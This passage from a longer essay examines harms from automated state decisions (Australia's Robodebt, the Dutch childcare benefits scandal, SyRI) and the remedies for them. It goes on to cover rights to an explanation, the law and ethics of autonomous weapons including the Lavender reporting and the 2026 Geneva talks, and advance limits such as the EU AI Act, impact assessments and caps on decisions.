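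Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, reporting no income. Her tax record shows $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. The department would infer that she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight she reported nothing and owed back much of her benefit, even though her reports and her tax record were both correct. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who advised the later public inquiry, points out that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

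The department then asked her to explain the difference. If she couldn't, perhaps because she had thrown away her payslips years earlier, it treated the average as proof of a debt. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, or sent debt collectors. In this way the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

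Few people who received robodebt notices could have had a proper hearing. A manager in the department's appeals branch said in evidence that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). If one in ten recipients had appealed when 20,000 notices were going out each week, the tribunal would have received 104,000 cases a year from this scheme alone, eight times as many as it was deciding.

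Some people appealed and won. In 2017 the tribunal ruled that debts calculated in this way were not enforceable. The manager had not read that ruling. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found that the department neither appealed against such rulings nor followed them. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions. By not appealing, the department kept the rulings out of public view, so one claimant's win did not help others in the same position.

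Officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. In late 2014, lawyers for the welfare policy department warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new law was needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017 and the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that.

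### Repairing Robodebt

The first part of the repair was the best. On 29 May 2020, the government announced that it would refund every payment on a debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's account quoted in Barnold Law (2021). It then reduced the outstanding debts to zero. People did not have to prove that their own debt was wrong, and by June 2021 the government had refunded $707.9 million.

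That month the Federal Court also approved a $112 million settlement of a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. After legal costs, this left roughly $260 each for about 394,000 people, much like interest on the money the government had held. The judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

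The Royal Commission then obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a much stronger claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew their conduct was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both. In September 2024, two members of the original class applied to appeal against the settlement. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, again without admitting liability, and the court approved this on 23 June 2026. The size of the compensation therefore depended on evidence that took a public inquiry to uncover.

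Under the new robodebt settlement, people who had money taken by the government for an averaged debt can usually choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment and receive up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience caused by a financial loss, and up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

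But this time people had to register. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 affected people did so. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that those who did not register would get nothing and would still be bound by the settlement unless they opted out. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. One objector argued that vulnerable people, who had received the first settlement without registering, were unlikely to realise that the second was different. That objection seems serious, because the government had sent these people the debts and so had the records it needed to identify most of them.

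Deciding whether individual officials should answer for the scheme also took years. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people referred by the Royal Commission, appeared in March 2026, more than two and a half years after the Royal Commission's own report.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare by giving them money in advance. From 2013 the tax office used a model to choose which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a risk classification model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that this gave people of other nationalities higher scores.

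A high score led officials to examine a family's claim, but most of the harm came from the rules they then applied. If parents could not document all their childcare costs, or had paid slightly less than their own share, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* describes a student named Leysner, with three children under six, who received a bill for more than €100,000. She assumed it was a mistake. The ordeal lasted nine years, and she suffered from depression and separated from the children's father.

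The Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), most had low incomes, and the scandal disproportionately affected people from ethnic minorities. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. The government resigned in January 2021.

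The €30,000 is many times what most Australian victims will receive, although the Dutch debts were often much larger too. Because the payment was the same for everyone, parents did not have to calculate what years of hardship were worth before receiving anything. Parents who had lost more had to prove it in a slower procedure, and many waited for years. Receiving the money also did not let a mother find out whether her nationality had led officials to her file. Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva, in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, therefore ask not only for compensation but also for a binding ban on using nationality or ethnicity, or data that stand in for them, to score people's risk of fraud or crime.

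Neither scandal needed sophisticated software. Robodebt relied on simple division, and although the Dutch model did learn from data, Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) describes it as a small, though important and neglected, part of the affair. In both cases, officials made people prove they owed nothing, and did so to far more people than they could hear. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. If the other side has to disprove it, anyone who has lost a receipt, moved house or failed to understand the letter can become a debtor. An official who sends ten letters a week can follow up the few mistakes of this kind, but 20,000 letters a week will produce thousands of them.

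### Stopping a whole system

In March 2018, campaigners sued to stop SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, without waiting for its victims to come forward. In February 2020, The Hague District Court declared that the legislation on SyRI's use had no binding effect because the system was too opaque. Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, said it was one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system on human rights grounds (Scoop, *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*, 2020).

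The court refused to hear the claims of two private individuals who had joined the campaigners. They had no facts to show that SyRI had processed their data, and the judges did not think it was enough that it might do so. Such facts were hard to get because SyRI's operators told people they had been flagged only if they asked. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the public. In a country without such a rule, there might have been nobody entitled to challenge the same secret system.

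The judges also examined the system as a whole, which individual appeals rarely allow. The government had so far used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would link suspicion to poverty or an immigrant background. One wrongly flagged family could hardly have proved this risk. The state replied that staff checked the results for false alarms, but the court found this insufficient because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

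Such a ruling prevents future harm but does not identify or compensate people the system has already wronged. It also worked only because SyRI rested on a published law that judges could assess against the European Convention, whereas the problem with Robodebt was that it had no law of its own.

### What people are entitled to have explained

Someone who knows about a decision still needs to understand it. The fullest account of what they can demand comes from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent indicated that her credit was very good, although the phone company had refused her for insufficient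 creditworthiness.

The court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. Under the SCHUFA ruling, such decisions can include a credit score that someone else relies on heavily. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It must also be concise and intelligible, however complicated the calculation. Sending her the formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither would help her contest the result.

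The judges suggested telling people how far different data would have led to a different result, which could help. This is useful for learning systems because engineers can change an input and rerun the program even when they cannot interpret its weights. The city could tell the woman that her payments would have continued if she had not changed her address and bank account in the same week. She would then know what she had to explain. But many different changes would usually have reversed a decision, and a firm could pick the least embarrassing one to disclose. The requirement that the firm describe what it actually did should limit this, provided someone can check.

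A company does not have to publish its full algorithm. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must show that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The EU Court of Justice held that an Austrian rule generally denying access in such cases was incompatible with EU law. Outside review seems a fair compromise, since a regulator can check a formula that the customer could not use anyway. But the customer then depends on the regulator having the time and skill to do it.

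The case also shows how slowly the right works. An Austrian court ruled for the customer in October 2019, and more than five years later the judges in Luxembourg were still deciding what the firm had to tell her. Even a cooperative company normally has a month to answer a request, and can take longer if the request is complex, by which time a family may have missed its rent. The ruling also doesn't let a customer see how the firm scored everyone else, which she would need to show discrimination.

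### Huq's case against individual appeals

Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, also doubts that individual appeals are a good response to bad systems. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which suggests that adding human review to a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. He adds that the people who appeal are not a random sample of those who received wrong decisions, because richer and better-educated families are more likely to complain, including when the decision was right.

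An invented example shows how individual appeals could add more errors than they correct. An exam board uses a program to predict grades for 1,000 pupils at a rich school and 1,000 at a poor one, and the program grades 100 pupils at each school too low. Fifty of these pupils at the rich school appeal and win, but only ten at the poor school do. Another 100 pupils at the rich school, whose grades were correct, also appeal, and the reviewers raise 70 of their grades. The appeals have corrected 60 grades and made 70 wrong, so the number of wrong grades rises from 200 to 210. Ninety pupils at the poor school still have grades that are too low, compared with 50 at the rich school.

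Huq concludes that reviewers should judge whether the whole system is sound. An auditor or ombudsman would ask how many errors it makes, whether they fall mostly on vulnerable groups, and whether its designers can justify their choices given the best technology available. Regulators would enforce this standard, since complaints give a distorted picture of the errors.

Huq's main example from welfare supports part of this. Between 2013 and 2015 a Michigan system called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of the labels were wrong. Hearing more than 34,000 false accusations one by one would have been absurd when a single audit could have shown that the system should not be running. The state agency had little reason to check for errors, because penalties for fraud had raised its revenue from $3 million to $69 million. But the example fits badly with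 Huq's claim about human review. When staff worked with MiDAS, about 44 per cent of the accusations were false. Huq rightly calls this not much better than a coin toss, but it was about half the machine's rate.

The worry about rich appellants is also stronger for exams than for benefits. University places are limited, so if reviewers wrongly raise one pupil's grade, another pupil may lose a place. If a tribunal wrongly cancels somebody's debt, the treasury loses money but no other claimant is worse off.

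Evidence from Robodebt supports both sides. Besides the rulings against averaging, The Canberra Times reported 114 tribunal decisions that accepted it, and the Royal Commission found that these had not considered the relevant law. Two people with the same unlawful debt could therefore get opposite answers, as Huq would expect. However, an individual appeal exposed the illegality in 2017, well before any watchdog stopped the scheme. The Ombudsman investigated, but the Royal Commission found that deception by officials had shaped the Ombudsman's report. Someone with a wrong debt already knows that something is wrong, whereas auditors depend on what the audited body gives them.

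Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives each person whose rights the state has violated a right to a remedy. An audit that improves the program next year does not help someone who cannot pay rent now because of a wrong decision, and even a well-calibrated system will wrong some people. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. That seems right, and the two can support each other. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency bring tribunal cases with important legal implications to the attention of senior officials, that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions, and that the government consider a body with power to audit automated decisions. If appeals and audits were connected in this way, an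 agency that lost an appeal because of a general flaw would have to look for everyone else affected by it.

### Remedies on the scale of the harm

Four kinds of remedy could work at the speed and volume of the decisions themselves, and they help different people.

Automatic suspension means that an agency cannot act on a decision while somebody is disputing it. The Royal Commission recommended this for debts, unless a law expressly says otherwise. Suspension delays payments to the treasury somewhat, and dishonest claimants will dispute their debts to gain time. But a family without savings does not have to pay first and wait for a refund. When an agency decides to stop a benefit, the equivalent is to keep paying it until a person has considered the objection. Suspension protects only those who object, however, and many of Robodebt's victims paid without objecting.

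Placing the burden of proof on the operator protects the people who never reply. An agency that wants money back would have to show, from payslips or employers' records, that the person owed it, and would lose if it couldn't. This would also slow the agency down, because it could demand repayment of only as many debts as its staff could prove. It would miss some real overpayments, though Robodebt suggests that these may be fewer than officials hope. According to an extract from the Royal Commission's report in Self-Employed Australia, staff had probably already found most of the overpayments by checking about 20,000 files for each earlier year. The rule should be narrower for new applications, where it is reasonable to ask for a tenancy agreement or proof of income because applicants usually have them.

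When prevention fails, an agency can reopen every affected case, as Australia did in 2020. This reaches people who are ill, have moved or don't know they were wronged, and it makes the agency responsible for finding the errors. It depends on good records and a government willing to admit that the whole method was wrong. Before Australia's government admitted this, it lost a series of tribunal cases without changing its approach.

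Collective actions are for cases where a government or company won't admit its error. They make small claims worth bringing and can force the release of documents, although in Australia's Robodebt case it took a Royal Commission to obtain the most important ones. They are also expensive. In the second Robodebt settlement, up to $108.5 million of the $548.5 million, about a fifth, could go to lawyers, the firm that financed the appeal and the cost of administering the payments. The claimants' side had proposed a higher total, but the judge cut the financing firm's share from the $71.25 million it wanted to $35 million.

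A rule on the burden of proof would have helped most in both scandals, because it would have stopped most of the false debts before anyone had to appeal. Later remedies still matter for harm that gets through, but they cannot repair all of it. The Australian judge noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. The settlement pays their estates reasonable funeral costs and lets close relatives claim if the death made them mentally ill.

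## Decisions to kill

Australia can pay the relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, but it cannot put anything right for the dead. The same is true when a weapon kills someone by mistake, so only prevention can protect the person killed. In *General comment No. 36* (2019), on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee tells states to investigate suspected unlawful killings, even in war, and warns that leaving relatives without information about a death may violate the relatives' own rights.

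A News describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks a target without anyone having to approve the strike. The person who switches it on may not know what it will hit, when or where. An ordinary military drone is not autonomous in this sense, because a pilot steers and fires it from a distance. Activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armies have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not widely.

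### The right to life in peace and war

The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a killing can comply with national law and still be arbitrary under article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if it is unjust, unnecessary or disproportionate, or if it lacks predictability and due process.

In peacetime, police may kill intentionally only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. A police robot that shot a fleeing burglar would violate article 6 even if it had identified him correctly.

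War is different because soldiers may attack enemy soldiers who threaten nobody at that moment, even while they sleep. The committee accepts that force consistent with the laws of war is generally not arbitrary. It adds that article 6 still applies, and that breaches of those laws which endanger civilians violate it too. Most of the legal argument about autonomous weapons therefore turns on three rules from the laws of war:

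- Distinction: armies may attack fighters and military objects, but not civilians, unless the civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who surrender, or whose wounds put them out of action, are also protected.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

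A machine may recognise a tank quite reliably, but it would have much more difficulty recognising that a man with a rifle is trying to surrender, or that he is a farmer guarding his goats. Software can estimate how many civilians are in a building, but deciding how many deaths would be justified to destroy a bridge is a value judgement. A weapon that has lost radio contact can call off a mistaken attack only if it detects the error itself.

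In the committee's view, states should not develop and use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless someone has established that their use conforms with article 6 and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but does not ban such weapons outright. The committee does not specify what proof would be enough. The United States and Israel have also long disputed that the covenant applies to what their forces do abroad.

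### Missiles and people

The best case for letting a machine fire by itself is defence against missiles. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, skimming the sea at 600 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 33 seconds. An officer might have time to approve one shot, but not six shots at missiles coming from different directions. Warships have therefore carried guns with an automatic mode, such as the American Phalanx, for decades.

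This case is strong for reasons besides speed. If nobody fires, the crew will probably die. The target is an object, which the system can recognise by its speed and course. The gun protects one ship for a limited time, usually far from civilians, and a sailor can switch it off when friendly aircraft are near.

Automated air defenses still make fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. British investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. Crews can reduce this danger by using better identification signals and keeping the automatic mode for real attacks, but some risk will remain, and somebody has to accept it.

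For weapons that select people, the usual argument from speed is that an army whose weapons wait for human approval will lose to an army whose weapons do not, so each must automate. The pressure is real, but each army would be creating the emergency that the other cites, which also gives both a reason to agree on a limit. Jamming is a more practical reason to automate. A drone that loses its radio link on the way to a target can no longer receive human approval, and armies in Ukraine constantly jam each other's drones. But a soldier could choose the target before the link fails, and the drone would only have to finish the approach.

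People do not cross 20 kilometres in half a minute, as a missile can, and whether someone is a lawful target depends on status and conduct, which a sensor cannot determine from speed and course. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, makes roughly this distinction between people and other targets. According to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, the ICRC calls for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and restricts the others so that they behave predictably. The distinction is imperfect, since tanks and aircraft have people inside, but it allows the missile defences for which the argument from speed is strongest.

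### Lavender

Speed can also weaken human judgement even when people approve every strike. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender, which was trained on data about known militants and scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

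Early in the war, the officers said, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. After that, it let officers treat the list much as they would treat a human decision. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man. Two said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant.

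The Israeli army denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack was lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the army's records. General Comment No. 36 asks states to generally disclose how they identify targets and the legal basis for specific attacks, which would help here.

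If the officers are right, reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. At an hour per name, 200 analysts could have done it in under five weeks. An hour may still be too little to decide that a man should die, and an army at war has other work for its analysts. But unlike a ship's crew under missile attack, the army could have taken longer. The review was short because commanders wanted many targets quickly.

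An error rate of 10 per cent across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Some of the mistakes the officers described resemble those made in benefits offices. Lavender flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking that the target was a man would have caught almost none of these mistakes.

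Israel and the United States have since used AI-based targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. Public information does not always show how much a person did in a given attack, as A News points out, so outsiders may be unable to tell a strike with careful human review from one with almost none.

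### Whether machines might kill fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It does not panic, take revenge or rape. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

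If he is right, the duty of precaution seems to favour the machine. A commander who can attack the same target in two ways, with the same military advantage, should choose the one likely to kill fewer civilians. Anyone who cares about the right to life has to take this argument seriously, even when it comes from arms manufacturers.

A lower rate of mistakes does not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an army makes 100 strikes a month and kills one civilian per strike on average. A new system halves that rate and lets the army make 400 strikes a month. Civilian deaths rise from 100 a month to 200. The extra strikes might shorten the war, or they might only hit a longer list of less important targets.

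Mistakes are also harder to count in war than in a benefits office. Some of Robodebt's victims complained that they owed nothing, but people killed by mistake cannot complain. If an army records every man it kills as a militant, its weapons will appear very accurate even if many of those men were civilians. Arkin's claim is about what well-designed machines could do, but to meet the UN Human Rights Committee's condition, a state would need evidence about a particular weapon in the places where it will be used.

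### Who would answer for an unlawful death

Sparrow claims that nobody can be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. This claim depends on excusing the programmer, the commander and the weapon, each for a different reason. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon might choose badly. The commander's orders did not determine whom it would attack. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

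Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who choose for themselves whom to shoot but are not fully responsible for it. The comparison suggests a reason not to excuse the commander, since people blame the adults who send children to fight. A commander who releases a weapon in a crowded town, knowing that it confuses farmers with fighters, deserves blame whoever dies. Sparrow can reply that this covers only recklessness, and that a careful commander whose weapon kills a child is still blameless. That seems true, but the same is true of a careful commander whose shell goes astray, and few people think this alone makes artillery unjust.

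The argument's most doubtful premise is that an army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. No army has ever met this condition if it requires someone to be guilty of every wrongful death. If it instead requires somebody to investigate, explain and fix what went wrong, an army with autonomous weapons could meet it, as long as the army keeps records and lets someone independent read them.

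A more practical legal difficulty is proving what a commander knew. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for cyber weapons that act without human approval. A prosecutor might argue that a commander who had read about the weapon's weaknesses should have known what it would do. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a similar argument in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat officer. Its appeal judges held that a superior must have had information that put him on notice of crimes, and that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court has a broader rule for military commanders, who can be guilty if they "should have known". But a weapon that acts in seconds may give no warning that anyone could have noticed.

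Both rules concern crimes that a commander's subordinates commit, and a weapon cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would therefore probably do better to treat the attack as the commander's own. The difficulty would then be proving intention, because deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime and hitting them by honest mistake usually isn't. Under the court's treaty, people intend a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Someone who approves thousands of strikes on a list that is one-tenth wrong knows that some will hit people who are not fighters. A charge about the whole campaign might therefore succeed where a charge about a single death would fail, but this argument is untested.

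The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for such harm as "war torts", whether or not anyone committed a crime. That would help families, and it fits the general rule that a state is responsible for its forces whatever software they use. But it would not provide the punishment that the covenant requires after an arbitrary killing, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost.

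Malik and colleagues want elected representatives to be able to ask questions too. Under their proposal, a government would have to notify a parliamentary committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for attacks that could affect civilian infrastructure, and the committee could interview the staff who reviewed the weapon. They compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these committees access to secrets often bar them from information about current operations.

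### Whether a calculation can wrong the person it kills

All these objections would weaken if autonomous weapons became accurate and armies became open about them. The argument from dignity would not, because it applies even when the weapon kills a lawful target. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, defended a version of it in 2012, as did Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, in the years that followed. In outline:

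1. Every human being has a worth that anyone who kills must take into account, even when the killing is lawful.
2. Taking it into account means that somebody considers whether this person should die, understands what a death is, and could decide to spare them.
3. A machine cannot do this, since it only compares data from its sensors with a profile.
4. So a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs that person, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same one.

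Campaigners put this more briefly. Human Rights Watch (2025) objects that the weapons rely on algorithms that "reduce people to data points".

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that the argument applies to other weapons as well as autonomous ones. For a family under bombardment, it makes little difference whether a pilot or a program released the bomb, and neither knew who they were. He also worries that invoking dignity against every disturbing technology will weaken the idea. Human involvement can even make a death worse, as when a soldier kills out of hatred or humiliates the victim first.

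A defender of the argument can answer that the second premise does not require the killer to know the victim. An artillery officer who orders fire on a trench has decided that the people in it at that time should be attacked, whereas the owner of an autonomous weapon has decided only that anyone matching a description may be attacked. The difference is real but one of degree, because a weapon that searches one field for ten minutes is close to artillery, while one that searches a province for a month is not.

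The officers' account of Lavender shows that human approval is not enough to meet the second premise, because spending twenty seconds checking a target's sex is not considering whether he should die. If the dignity argument is sound, it rules out that procedure as much as a fully autonomous drone. It does not rule out missile defences, because missiles are not owed consideration.

The dignity argument does not settle the choice Arkin describes. If a machine killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, anyone who insisted on using soldiers would have to justify that choice to the families of the five additional dead. Asaro and Heyns would say that respect for persons does not depend on numbers, but the people who die also have rights, and if the difference in deaths were large enough, insisting on soldiers would be very hard to defend. As long as nobody has shown that such a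 difference exists, dignity is a good reason not to build weapons that hunt people.

### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of experts from its member states finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. The group's final report affirms that obeying international law requires human control and judgement.

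Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text of the report. The final version no longer mentions whether the weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable, and it drops ethical considerations. It also covers only the laws of war, while earlier versions covered all international law. That change matters most for human rights because the laws of war do not govern police who use such weapons in peacetime. Turkey accepted the report but, according to a United Nations transcript, insisted that its references to control did not require constant human control of a weapon.

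The convention's member states then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Antena 3 adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, and that China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states willing to consider a new protocol. China has in the past defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few real ones would qualify.

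The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Early on 21 November, after arguing overnight over a few words, they gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether that instrument should be binding. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible, but the ICRC called the mandate a missed opportunity.

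The existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and they forbid anyone to use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Opponents of a treaty argue that these laws are enough. But each government now decides for itself, usually in secret, whether its weapon complies with them. A treaty could set a common standard and settle questions that the general rules leave open, such as whether a machine may target people at all.

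Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. A News reports that in October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. A treaty made outside the convention would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them.

### What the United States says it agreed with China

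On 20 November, as the Geneva talks were ending, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

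The narrower version of the understanding would cover the start of an invasion but perhaps not a drone that picks out one man in a street. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It could still be valuable if it stops either side from letting software start a war, the decision in which each has most to fear from the other's speed. Even the broader version would protect individual targets much less, because an officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds counts as involved.

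## Whether limits set in advance can replace supervision in the moment

An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds protects hardly anyone, and a ship's crew facing six missiles has even less time. People could instead decide beforehand what a system may do, test whether it stays within those limits, and build in ways to stop it when it doesn't. Wiener's point that designers cannot foresee everything also applies to people who set limits, so good limits have to work against mistakes that nobody expected.

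### Bans and impact assessments

The simplest limit is a ban. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited some uses outright, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality, or building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet. Under a ban, nobody has to review whether a particular prediction was right. But bans suit only uses that are wrong nearly every time, and most uses of software for benefits, loans and hiring are not. The word "solely" also causes the same problem here as in the GDPR, because a police force can try to avoid the ban by adding one more fact to the profile.

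For systems that are useful but dangerous, the usual tool is an impact assessment before release. Article 27 of the AI Act will require one from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, how it is likely to harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs. They must then notify a regulator of the results. This duty, like the other high-risk rules, has been delayed to December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks such changes only give the EU more time.

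Article 27 does not say how much harm is too much, and the regulator does not have to approve the launch. A city could truthfully report that its system will wrongly stop some people's rent money, submit the form and switch the system on.

The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, its method for assessing the risks of AI systems, as non-binding guidance in November 2024. Assessors first look at the setting to see how risky the system is, then consult the people it may affect. They estimate how severe and how likely each possible harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether it could be undone. They then plan how to prevent or reduce the harm, and repeat the assessment as conditions change.

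Consultation is probably the most valuable step, because the city could have heard from a women's refuge before its software began flagging people as suspicious for moving house and changing banks in the same week. But assessors find only the harms that somebody thinks of, and they often work for the body that wants to launch the system. The organisation may also depart from the plan they assessed, as HMRC did after its child benefit pilot.

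### Caps, delays and samples

Other limits do not depend on anyone foreseeing the particular mistake. The number of people a system wrongs before its operator notices is roughly:

people wronged = decisions per day × share that are wrong × days until somebody notices

If software stops 2,000 payments a day, 3 per cent of them wrongly, and the office takes ten days to notice, 600 people lose payments wrongly. With the same software and a cap of 100 stops a day, 30 people do. Even if the office has misjudged the error rate and every decision is wrong, the cap limits the harm to 1,000 people. Starting in one district, or with one type of claim, limits the harm in the same way. The drawback is that real fraud goes on for longer. A cap makes sense for decisions that take something away from people, whereas a cap on new awards would make claimants wait.

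Delays before irreversible steps affect the last term of the formula, because they let somebody notice a mistake before the harm occurs. They are most useful before an eviction, a deportation or the deletion of records. A delay helps only if information can arrive during it. A month's wait may prevent a wrong decision if the claimant first gets a letter she can understand and answer, but if nobody tells her about the wait, it only postpones that decision.

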